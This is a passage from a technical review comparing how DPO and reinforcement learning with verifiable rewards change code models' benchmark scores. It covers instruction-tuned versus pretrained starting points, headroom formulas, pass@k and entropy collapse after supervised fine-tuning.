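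With DPO, the 8B model lost 2.8 points on HumanEval+, or between four and five problems, while its overall average rose by 4.1 points. DPO could still improve the model in other areas. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 to 42.0, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, rose from 12.4 to 33.5. The two larger models' code scores were flat, changing by only one or two problems on HumanEval+. The RLVR stage rewarded mathematics and instruction following, not programming.

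Programming prompts made up about 15% of the prompts for SFT but only about 3% of the preference pool for DPO. Lambert and colleagues also chose the better answer in each pair by comparing the answers, so a program could be chosen without passing a test.

In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) ran DPO with the same preference data on three instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first had gone through SFT on the Tülu 3 instruction data, the second on SmolTalk, a more conversational dataset, and the third on TuluTalk, their own selection from both. SFT had raised the pretrained model's HumanEval pass@1 from 34.8% to between 54.5% and 58.5%. DPO then lowered the three scores by 2.4, 0.4 and 0.8 points. On HumanEval+, the scores fell by 2.6, 3.7 and 3.2 points, while each model's average over all fourteen benchmarks rose by about 1.5 points.

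Each of these losses would be weak evidence alone, and the three runs aren't independent experiments because they share a pretrained model, a preference dataset and a benchmark. But the first run repeats the Tülu 3 recipe at 8B, and its HumanEval+ loss at pass@1 (2.6 points) is almost the same as the loss Lambert and colleagues measured at pass@10 (2.8 points). So the choice of metric doesn't explain the decline.

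The evaluation set-up can matter more than the metric. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, DPO raised the score of Lambert and colleagues' 8B model from 76.2 to 84.3. When Djuhera and colleagues repeated the recipe, DPO lowered the score from 74.4 to 69.5. One visible difference is that the first group put eight worked examples in the prompt and the second group put five. Because the effect changed sign between two evaluations of nearly the same model, a loss of two or three points in a single paper is somewhat doubtful. The code losses are more believable because they appeared in both evaluations.

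Lambert and colleagues' tables also include Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Nemotron 70B, which Nvidia made by training Meta's model further on preferences. The AlpacaEval 2 score nearly doubled, from 33.4 to 66.1. HumanEval pass@10 barely changed, from 93.6 to 94.1, but HumanEval+ fell from 89.5 to 85.5. A formatting fault would have lowered both code scores, since the two benchmarks use the same problems. More likely, Nemotron's programs still handled ordinary inputs but failed on more of the unusual ones.

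### Large gains from pairs built for code

*CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported the clearest success. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 47.6% of HumanEval as a pretrained model and 73.2% after SFT on synthetic programming instructions. Preference training then raised the score to 83.5%, a gain of 17 problems. It also raised HumanEval+ from 68.3% to 76.2% and MBPP from 76.7% to 80.7%.

The method is called CodeDPO too. Like SelfCodeAlign, it turns functions from The Stack into programming tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a later model, then writes 15 programs and a set of tests for each task. Some of the tests are wrong, so passing them proves little. CodeDPO deals with this by scoring programs and tests together. Everything starts with a score of 1, and each round updates the score of a program $c$ as

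$$S_{\text{new}}(c) = (1-d)\,S_{\text{old}}(c) + d\sum_{t\,:\,c\text{ passes }t} S_{\text{old}}(t)$$

where $d$ is a constant between 0 and 1 and the sum runs over the tests that the program passes. Tests gain score in the same way from the programs that pass them.

Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 1, and program C passes only test 3. With $d = 0.5$, A scores 1.5 after one round, and B and C both score 1.0. After two rounds, A scores 2.0, B scores 1.25, and C scores 1.0. B and C each pass one test, but B scores higher because A also passes test 1. Programs with clearly different scores form about 93,000 correctness pairs. Another 21,000 pairs match a faster program with a slower one.

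Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the pretrained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B shows how much the labels matter. The model scored 31.5% on HumanEval at the start. It fell to 21.3% after training on pairs picked at random from the same generated programs. It reached 34.8% when they treated every test as correct and paired a program that passed with one that failed, and 42.1% when they used the full scoring. Sivapiran and Uddin also paired passing answers with failing ones, so their labels are closest to the ones that gave 34.8%. Errors in the tests may therefore have limited their gain.

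Some of CodeDPO's success probably comes from imitating a stronger model. The models it trained learned from the answers of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which is stronger than any of them. SFT on the best programs alone brought the 1.3B model to 39.0%, about 70% of the way from its starting score to the DPO result. CodeDPO's loss also includes an SFT term on the chosen program, so imitation continues during the preference step.

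### The same pairs from both starting points

Zhang and colleagues tried their pairs on four pretrained models and four Magicoder models. The Magicoder models are versions of Code Llama 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B that had gone through SFT on programming instructions. This comes close to a second test of the two pathways. The average gains, calculated from the published scores, are these:

| Starting models | HumanEval, points | HumanEval, relative | HumanEval+, points | MBPP, points |
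|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pretrained | +11.0 | +28% | +7.8 | +3.4 |
| Four instruction-tuned | +9.0 | +15% | +8.4 | +4.2 |

All eight models improved on all three benchmarks. The pretrained models' percentage gain on HumanEval was nearly twice that of the others, but most of that difference comes from dividing by lower starting scores. In points, they gained two more than the others on HumanEval and slightly less on the other two benchmarks.

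The DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B models allow a closer comparison, because two of the Magicoder models were trained from the pretrained one. With DPO, the pretrained model gained 12.2 points on HumanEval and 2.0 on MBPP, while the stronger of the two Magicoder models gained 10.4 and 4.0. The pretrained model still reached only 59.8% on HumanEval, far below the 73.2% that the Magicoder model scored before any preference training, so DPO did not make up for the missing SFT.

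Zhang and colleagues also trained the same eight models on pairs from Code-Optimise, an earlier method that draws on only 384 training problems from MBPP. This time the instruction-tuned models lost 2.3 points on HumanEval on average and the pretrained ones stayed level. On MBPP, the source of the training problems, the instruction-tuned models gained 0.8 points and the pretrained ones 2.6. That is roughly Sivapiran and Uddin's pattern, and it appeared and disappeared with the preference data while the starting models stayed the same. (Zhang and colleagues had to reproduce Code-Optimise themselves, and people tend to tune their own method with more care than a rival's.)

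### Small sets of self-written pairs

Preference alignment can improve a code model without using a stronger model's answers. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected problems with unit tests from programming sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces. They had an instruction-tuned model answer each problem eight times, then randomly paired one passing answer with one failing answer. This produced only about 3,000 pairs per model. After training on these pairs, CodeQwen1.5 7B rose from 82.9% to 87.8% on HumanEval and from 78.3% to 80.4% on MBPP. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B gained 1.9 and 2.2 points on the two benchmarks, and Code Llama 7B Instruct gained 3.7 and 2.3.

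Miao and colleagues also ran SFT on the passing answers alone. It did worse than DPO for all three models and often lowered their scores. On HumanEval, CodeQwen1.5 fell to 79.3% and Code Llama to 36.0%. SFT on chosen answers also lowered the average scores of instruction-tuned models in the pathway study. An instruction-tuned model may have little to gain from copying programs it can already write, which would explain why the rejected answers made such a difference here.

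In another experiment, Miao and colleagues swapped the data, so that CodeQwen1.5 learned from DeepSeek-Coder's pairs and DeepSeek-Coder learned from CodeQwen1.5's. CodeQwen1.5 still improved, but by less. DeepSeek-Coder ended about one point below its starting score on three of four benchmarks. The drops are too small to be strong evidence, but both models did better when trained on their own answers.

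Training a model on pairs of its own answers, labelled by tests, doesn't always help much. *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary DPO as a baseline for a variant that gives extra weight to the part of a program where errors tend to occur. Each model trained on 5,000 pairs of its own answers. Ordinary DPO didn't help the two pretrained models more than the three instruction-tuned ones. On HumanEval, it raised the pretrained models by 1.3 and 1.2 points and the instruction-tuned models by 0.6, 1.3 and 3.0. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set of competition problems, no model's average changed by more than 0.6 points.

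The new variant did better. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the DeepSeek-Coder model that had already reached 83.5% on HumanEval with CodeDPO, and the score rose to 87.2%. A second round of preference training can evidently still help a model that has been through SFT and a long first round.

### Code Llama Instruct in three experiments

Code Llama 7B Instruct got worse after preference alignment in the pathway study but improved in two others, so the three studies can be compared on the same starting model. The scores are HumanEval pass@1 in percent.

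| Experiment | Start | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivapiran and Uddin | 39.0 | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Miao and colleagues | 39.0 | no SFT | 42.7 |
| Weyssow and colleagues, DPO only | 37.9 | no SFT | 42.3 |
| Weyssow and colleagues, SFT then DPO | 37.9 | 51.2 | 43.1 |

Weyssow and colleagues correctly report that SFT and DPO together improved correctness, but the improvement came from SFT, and DPO took away more than half of it. They gave the released Instruct model SFT on roughly 96,000 answers written by GPT-4, then DPO on 9,500 pairs from CodeUltraFeedback, in which GPT-3.5 had rated answers from fourteen models for qualities such as readability and style. On HumanEval, the final model scored 5.2 points higher than the Instruct model but 8.1 points lower than the SFT model. That drop is the largest that a preference step caused on HumanEval for any instruction-tuned model in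 these experiments. On HumanEval+, the score rose from 33.2% to 45.6% after SFT, then fell to 36.7% after DPO.

In this table, DPO helped when it was applied directly to the released model and hurt when another round of SFT came first. The preference data also differ between experiments, so the extra SFT may not explain the pattern. Weyssow and colleagues' two DPO runs used the same preference pairs and ended within a point of each other, although one started 13 points higher. These pairs may pull a model towards a certain way of programming that passes about 43% of the problems, whatever the model could do before. If so, DPO would help a weak starting model and hurt a strong one.

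Miao and colleagues started from the same score as Sivapiran and Uddin, 39.0%, so these two studies are the easiest to compare. Miao and colleagues used about 3,000 pairs on problems that came with unit tests. Sivapiran and Uddin used 70,435 pairs on synthetic problems and ran a long round of SFT before DPO. The final scores differ by 5.5 points, or nine problems. By Wang's rule of thumb, a gap that size on HumanEval is not significant, so even this difference could be partly due to chance.

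### Which differences go with gains?

The next table compares scores immediately before and after the preference step for models that had already been through SFT. Scores are HumanEval pass@1 in percent unless marked otherwise.

| Experiment | Model entering the preference step | Who wrote the answers | How the better answer was chosen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weyssow and colleagues | Code Llama 7B Instruct after more SFT | Fourteen models | Ratings by GPT-3.5 | 51.2 | 43.1 |
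| Zhang and colleagues, Code-Optimise pairs | Magicoder 6.7B | The model itself | Tests | 73.2 | 68.9 |
| Sivapiran and Uddin | Code Llama 7B Instruct after more SFT | Code Llama 7B | Tests | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B after Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 and other models | Comparison of answers | 58.5 | 56.1 |
| Lambert and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | Tülu 3 and other models | Comparison of answers | 86.2 (pass@10) | 83.9 (pass@10) |
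| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary DPO | Magicoder 6.7B | The model itself | Tests | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| Miao and colleagues | CodeQwen1.5 7B | The model itself | Tests | 82.9 | 87.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CodeDPO pairs | Magicoder 6.7B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Tests | 73.2 | 83.5 |

Test-based labels seem to improve the odds of a gain without guaranteeing one. All three gains in the table used them, and all three cases without them ended in a loss. But two of the five cases with tests also ended in a loss, and Code Llama gained from Weyssow and colleagues' ratings when DPO was used without extra SFT.

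Model size explains little of the difference in results. Tülu 3's code scores fell at 8B and held steady at 70B and 405B, but the biggest gains across the experiments went to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The evidence on the source of the answers is mixed. Miao and colleagues' models did better with their own answers, while CodeDPO's gains came from a much stronger model's answers.

Every model in the table had already been through SFT, so prior SFT can't explain why some gained and others lost. The amount of earlier training may matter. In the *Focused-DPO* experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct gained the least from ordinary DPO on HumanEval, and its developers had already used SFT and DPO on a very large scale. But it also had the highest starting score, 91.5%, so it had the least room to improve.

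The size of an effect can differ greatly between pass@1 and pass@10. When Weyssow and colleagues applied DPO directly to Code Llama Instruct, pass@1 rose by 4.4 points and pass@10 by 20.1. When they applied DPO after their SFT, both metrics fell, so the two metrics agreed in both cases on whether DPO helped or hurt.

A comparison across papers can't isolate a cause because too much differs between them. CodeDPO and the Tülu 3 recipe differ in the share of code in the data, the labels, the source of the answers and the loss. Zhang and colleagues also trained for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Djuhera and colleagues trained for one epoch, with a learning rate taken from Tülu 3 that was a tenth of the one Zhang and colleagues used. Baseline scores differ too. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct starts at 91.5% on HumanEval in *Focused-DPO* and at 85.4% in the pathway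 study, a larger gap than most of the effects in dispute.

Publication is also biased toward methods that work. The largest gains come from papers that propose methods for improving code models, and these papers would have been less likely to be published if the methods had failed. Programming was one skill among many in the work of Lambert et al. and Djuhera et al., so a small loss on HumanEval did not prevent publication.

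The three Magicoder rows avoid some of these problems because they all start from the same instruction-tuned model with the same score. Preference training changed that score by −4.3, +3.0 and +10.4 points. Instruction tuning alone can't explain the loss, because the same tuned model gained in the other two cases. The rows don't show which part of the training caused the results to differ, since CodeDPO had more preference pairs, a stronger model to write them and an added SFT term. Instruction tuning could still make a model more sensitive to poor preference data, and the Code-Optimise results fit that idea, since pretrained models held steady while tuned ones declined.

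## Do instruction-tuned models have less left to gain?

The simplest explanation for small gains is that instruction tuning has already achieved most of the available improvement. The benchmark has a maximum score, and the model may be limited by the share of problems it solves at least once in many tries. A training method that keeps the model close to a reference model also limits how far it can raise any pass rate. Each of these limits can make an instruction-tuned model's gain small, especially as a percentage, but none can lower a score. In the pathway study, the models with the most room to improve were also often not the ones that gained.

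### The benchmark's ceiling

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, describes a rise in HumanEval success rates from single digits to over 95%, which leaves the strongest models little room to improve. The models in the pathway study were weaker, but the maximum score already limits their possible gains. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder started at 85.4%, so even a perfect score would have been a relative gain of only 17%, compared with 169% for pretrained Llama 3, which started at 37.2%.

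In practice, the highest average score a model can get on CODAL is probably below the maximum of 10. When Weyssow and colleagues built their preference dataset, GPT-3.5 gave even GPT-4 Turbo an average of only 3.98 on a scale of 1 to 5, which is equivalent to about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. This comparison is rough, because the judge rated four answers at once for the dataset and rates one at a time for the benchmark. But it suggests that instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, which started at 7.59, was already near the highest average this judge gives.

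### The limit set by the reference model

The closed-form optimum behind DPO also shows how much a pass rate can rise when training penalises distance from a reference model. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the same objective and optimum for RLVR, where the reward is 1 for a passing program and 0 for a failing one. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model passes a given problem. The optimum multiplies the probability of every passing program by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the failing programs as they were, and then rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to one. The new pass rate is therefore

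$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

Dividing $p^*$ by $1-p^*$ gives a simpler form:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

So training multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor whatever the starting point. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this optimum is unique, so no other distribution of answers scores as well on the objective. With $1/\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72, and the formula gives these results:

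| Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 | 163% |
| 40% | 64.4% | 24.4 | 61% |
| 85% | 93.9% | 8.9 | 10% |

The relative gain approaches 172% as $p$ nears zero and shrinks steadily as $p$ rises. The gain in percentage points peaks at $p = 1/(1+e^{1/(2\beta)})$, which is about 38% here, and a model that starts there rises to 62%. Two models can therefore respond to training in the same way and still have very different relative gains because one started lower.

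This limit depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises a 2% pass rate to 99.8%. DPO on test-labelled pairs has no fixed limit even in theory. If the passing program wins every comparison, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. Real runs stop long before such an optimum, so the odds multiplier is more useful for measuring how far a run moved the model than for predicting where the run will end.

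### Two models with the same average

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and two models with the same benchmark average can have very different pass rates on individual problems. Suppose two models both score 60%. The first passes every problem 60% of the time, and training with $1/\beta = 1$ can raise its score to 80%. The second always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The formula leaves pass rates of 0 and 1 unchanged, so this model stays at 60%.

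These are the two extremes. The formula's curve bends downward, so for a given average pass rate, the gain is largest when all problems have the same pass rate and shrinks as the rates spread toward 0 and 100%. If SFT makes a model's samples more alike, it could push the pass rates toward 0 and 100%, reducing the possible gain in a way that can't be detected from pass@1.

With five samples per problem, the first model solves 99% of the problems at least once, while the second still solves 60%. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k thus roughly measures how much a model could gain from becoming more reliable on problems it can already solve.

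### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have debated since 2025 whether RLVR does anything more than close that gap. The question matters for preference alignment too, because a model that trains only on its own answers can be rewarded only for programs it manages to write.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models were better with one sample. With enough samples the starting models caught up and then overtook them, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one run they trained the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. Its scores on held-out problems from the same collection, in percent, were these:

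| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The programming experiments started from models that had already been through SFT, because RLVR on pretrained models was often unstable for code. One experiment trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 12,000 problems from LeetCode and a similar collection. Yue and colleagues list which of about fifty consecutive LiveCodeBench problems the model could solve. Before RLVR, it solved 23 of them at least once. Afterward it solved 20, having lost four and gained one. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because a program has to pass every unit test.

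Pass@k can fall even though the ideal solution keeps all the correct answers. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its failing answers removed and the proportions among its passing answers unchanged. A real network usually can't represent that distribution exactly, so training produces a different one, and the objective then gives more weight to the pass rate than to variety. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate model stays close to the filtered proportions but fails 7% of the time. Another fails only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single correct answer. For small enough $\beta$, the second model scores better on the objective. On a benchmark, such narrowing can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256.

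*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that RL with a curriculum can go beyond the base model's abilities. This is plausible because all problems share one set of parameters, even though the odds formula treats each problem separately. Practice on easier problems might therefore raise the pass rate on a hard one from nearly zero to a level at which sampling finds some successes to reward. The runs in the 2025 study lasted a few hundred steps, and Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training could overtake the starting model. Their results are good evidence about short RL runs on small models, but weaker evidence about RL in general.

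They also found that a model can gain new abilities by training on another model's answers. A version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat the pretrained version at every number of samples. The same may apply to preference pairs. CodeDPO's pairs came from a stronger model, so they were not limited in the same way by what the trained models could already do.

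The gap that remained after RLVR matters more for the headroom explanation than the dispute does. With all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tested, the mathematics models' pass@1 was still more than 40 points below what the starting model could reach in 256 tries, so training stopped helping well before the models reached their own ceilings.

### A large gain from SFT, then a small one from RL

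In a September 2026 study by NVIDIA, RL brought only small gains to a current code model after heavy SFT. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model, on competition problems. For SFT they used 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. SFT raised the score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, from 21.7% to 46.7% of the available points, and RL then raised it to 48.5%. On problems from the ICPC, a university contest, SFT raised the pass rate from 16.9% to 47.3%, and RL raised it to 51.0%.

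They also started RL from different points in the SFT stage. Without the added SFT, 30 steps of RL raised the IOI score from 21.7% to 24.9%. Runs of the same length from the checkpoints after one, two and three passes through the SFT data ended at 43.0%, 47.1% and 48.7%, so the model with the most SFT also finished with the highest score. RL added 3.2 points (a 15% relative gain) without the added SFT and 2.0 points (4%) after all three passes. As in the pathway study, the contrast looks much larger in relative terms than in points.

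Ficek and colleagues suggest three reasons for the modest gains. The SFT model was already strong. Each attempt could run to 255,000 tokens and got only one reward at the end, which makes it hard to tell which steps were responsible for the result. Finally, GRPO, the algorithm they used, learns by comparing samples for the same problem, so it learns nothing when they all pass or all fail.

With their groups of 16 samples, a problem with a pass rate of 40% almost always produces a mixed group, meaning one with both passes and fails. At a pass rate of 2%, only 28% of groups are mixed, and at 99% only 15%. Preference pairs labelled by tests also need both a pass and a fail. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on the original model, describes how the developers responded before RL by removing every task that the SFT model already solved in all of its attempts.

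A lack of headroom below the model's own ceiling doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. The finished model averaged 291 of the 600 IOI points with one attempt and 461 with 200, so a single try still fell well short of what it could reach. SFT, by contrast, had raised the ceiling. After SFT, the model averaged 280 points with one attempt, more than the starting model got with 200 (272). The reference limit played no part, because the RL stage had no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

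The study is only indirect evidence about preference alignment, because it used RLVR. Its "base" model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, was also NVIDIA's finished release rather than the pretrained version, which has "Base" added to its name. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the finished release had already gone through SFT on more than 18 million examples, RLVR that included 22,000 competition programming tasks, and RLHF. So the run without added SFT was a further round of RL on a fully post-trained model. Even the pretrained version had seen SFT-style answers to programming problems in its training corpus, which makes the distinction between pretrained and instruction-tuned models even less clear.

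A result in the same report suggests that heavy SFT does not always leave little for RL to add. NVIDIA's developers compared a model given about three passes of SFT followed by RLVR with one given about five passes of SFT and no RLVR. After a fairly short RLVR run, the first model matched or exceeded the second in every area they tested.

### Does headroom account for the results?

The odds multiplier allows a fairer comparison between models that started at different levels. If headroom were the whole explanation, pretrained and instruction-tuned models would have different relative gains but similar multipliers. The table shows multipliers calculated from HumanEval scores before and after alignment. They are approximate because the calculation treats each average as if it were a single pass rate.

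| Starting model and preference data | Before | After DPO | Relative change | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, pretrained, CodeDPO pairs | 47.6 | 59.8 | +26% | 1.6 |
| Magicoder 6.7B, instruction-tuned, CodeDPO pairs | 73.2 | 83.5 | +14% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained, pathway study | 37.2 | 53.0 | +42% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned, pathway study | 61.0 | 56.1 | −8% | 0.8 |

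Headroom explains the CodeDPO results well. The pretrained model's relative gain was almost twice as large, but training multiplied the instruction-tuned model's odds of solving a problem by more, so nothing suggests that instruction tuning made the training less effective. In the Llama 3 results, however, the instruction-tuned model's score fell after alignment. It would have risen to about 75% if alignment had multiplied the model's odds by as much as it did the pretrained model's.

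MBPP provides another test because the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each model had about the same room to improve. In the pathway study, the two versions of Llama 3 started within 2 points of each other, and the two versions of Code Llama within 1. After SFT and DPO, the pretrained versions had gained 6.0 and 5.2 points, and the instruction-tuned versions had lost 1.6 and 1.1. By Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between the two changes is only about two standard errors for each model, but it is in the same direction for both. The instruction-tuned models could still have had lower ceilings, if their pass rates on individual problems were nearer to 0 or 100%. Measuring pass@k for the ten starting models would settle this, but Sivapiran and Uddin report only pass@1.

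On CODAL, the best evidence that instruction-tuned models have less left to gain comes from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, whose average score barely moved. Sivapiran and Uddin call this saturation, but the scores on separate dimensions fit that explanation less well. The model had the most room to improve in instruction following, its weakest dimension at 6.25, yet that score fell to 6.21 with DPO and 6.01 with BoNBoN. Coding style, the next weakest, also fell slightly. DPO raised only the score for code explanation, which had started at 8.32.

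Lower starting scores did not lead to larger gains among the other instruction-tuned models either. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B started well below Llama 3 but did not improve, while Llama 3 gained more than a point. Code Llama started in the lower half of the scale and got worse. Its CODAL scores are suspect, but its HumanEval score also fell from 39.0%, which is close to the starting score at which the formula gives the largest possible gain in points. Miao and colleagues' gain from that same score shows that improvement was possible.

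The formula never gives a pass rate below the starting one, so a fall in the pass rate must have another cause. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves a similar result for GRPO with a pass/fail reward and a penalty for distance from the reference model. Over repeated updates, the pass rate settles above the reference model's. Both results describe ideal training on the problems that the reward covers. They don't rule out a fall caused by poor data or by a loss function that behaves differently in practice, or a fall on problems outside the training set.

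Headroom could still affect how much a harmful change lowers a model's score. A random change breaks a correct program more often than it repairs a wrong one, so a model that starts with more correct programs has more to break and fewer to repair. That would put instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage whenever training causes some damage. But it can't be the main reason for the losses in the pathway study, since instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder started with the most correct HumanEval programs and finished with just as many.

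## Does instruction tuning make a model harder to change?

Long SFT can leave a small model less able to improve through reinforcement learning (RL). Whether ordinary instruction tuning also limits improvement through DPO on fixed preference pairs is much less clear. Several instruction-tuned code models have improved a lot with later training. Even the code model that did worst after long SFT could still change, since its scores moved a lot during RL, mostly downward.

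### What loss of plasticity would look like

Sivapiran and Uddin inferred the loss of plasticity, or ability to change, from the smaller relative gains, so those gains can't also count as evidence for it. An independent test needs another measurement, such as how varied the model's samples are or how far training moves its probabilities, but the study reports neither of these.

Researchers don't agree on a definition of plasticity either. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses the word for a model's ability to improve through rewards after SFT. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen et al., 2025) defines it as the highest score RL could eventually reach minus the score after SFT. The second definition measures how much room a model has left to improve, so a model already close to its highest reachable score has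 low plasticity, however easily training changes it.

Entropy is easier to test. For the next token it is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A model that splits its probability equally between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the split is 99 to 1, the entropy is 0.06. SFT tends to lower entropy because its loss keeps falling as the probability of each example token approaches 1. At very low entropy, samples for the same prompt are nearly identical, so they usually pass or fail together.

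### How many prompts give a pair?

A preference pair labelled by tests needs one program that passes and one that fails. If each of $n$ independent samples passes with probability $p$, the chance of getting both is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

because $p^n$ is the chance that all of them pass and $(1-p)^n$ the chance that all of them fail. With ten samples per prompt, the results are:

| Pass rate $p$ | Chance of both outcomes | Pairs from 10,000 prompts, one each |
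|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 9,980 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 4,013 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 956 |

A developer can compensate by sampling more, but at a pass rate of 0.99 it takes about 51 samples per prompt to get back to 40%. The formula is symmetric, so prompts the model almost never solves are just as unproductive.

The supply of pairs depends on each prompt's pass rate rather than the average, so it shrinks if low entropy pushes those rates towards 0% or 100%. But a shortage of pairs can't explain the difference between the two pathways, because both used the same pairs.

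### A code model that did worse with more SFT

The most relevant experiment on code comes from Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They used SFT to train the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on 5,000 programming problems with worked reasoning, and saved versions of each model after between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained every saved version for 400 steps of RL with the same variant of GRPO, which compared eight samples per problem and rewarded only programs that passed all the tests. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds and tested the models on 40 problems from HumanEval+.

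The table gives averages over the three seeds, with scores in percent.

| Model and passes of SFT | Entropy before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@10 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1 | 66.3 | 80.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen 3B, 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 3B, 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3B, 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3 | 67.5 | 60.8 | 56.6 |
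| Qwen 3B, 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, 1.9 | 0.274 | 38.3 | 86.0 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, 3.8 | 0.285 | 41.3 | 85.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3 | 85.4 | 88.8 | 87.5 |

For Qwen, more SFT raised pass@1 before RL from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered the peak pass@10 during RL from 80.6% to 48.1%. The version with the best pass@1 was therefore the worst starting point for RL. DeepSeek's entropy also fell by more than half, but all four of its versions improved slightly and finished close together.

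Aphale and Liu explain the contrast by the amount of signal that GRPO receives. GRPO gives each sample an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If a share $\bar r$ of the group passes, the variance of these advantages is $\bar r(1-\bar r)$. For a group of $g$ independent samples, the expected value of $\bar r$ is $p$ and that of $\bar r^2$ is $p^2 + p(1-p)/g$, so the expected variance is

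$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

It is largest at a pass rate of 50% and zero when the model always passes or always fails. Aphale and Liu also calculate the pass rate below which the model learns nothing from more than half the groups, because those groups contain only failures or only passes. This threshold is 8.3% for groups of eight, and doubling the group size roughly halves it.

DeepSeek started at more than four times the threshold. The Qwen version with the most SFT also started above it, with a pass@1 of 18.7%, but in one of the three runs this fell to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200. At 2.0%, about 85% of groups would give no signal, compared with 19% at the start.

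### What the signal formula leaves unexplained

The formula shows when learning stops, but not why the pass rate fell. Before RL, the version with the most SFT had a higher pass rate than the one with the least, so it should have received slightly more signal (an expected variance of 0.133 against 0.112). Most of its fall in that run, from 18.7% to 8.5%, also came before it crossed the threshold. A model that gets no signal should stop changing, apart from the effects of leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights. Something in the early updates must therefore have made the model worse.

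Aphale and Liu tried two remedies, and neither worked. A penalty for moving away from the starting model might have limited such harm, but in the one run where they tried it, it lowered the peak pass@10 further, from 52.7% to 46.1%. They also raised entropy with label smoothing, a form of SFT that assigns a little probability to every token in the vocabulary. Pass@1 before RL rose to 60.0%, but pass@10 during RL never exceeded 21.4%. RL made this model much worse even though its entropy was high and its pass rate was far above the threshold. Higher entropy helps only if it comes from plausible alternatives, and label smoothing also spreads probability over tokens that make no sense.

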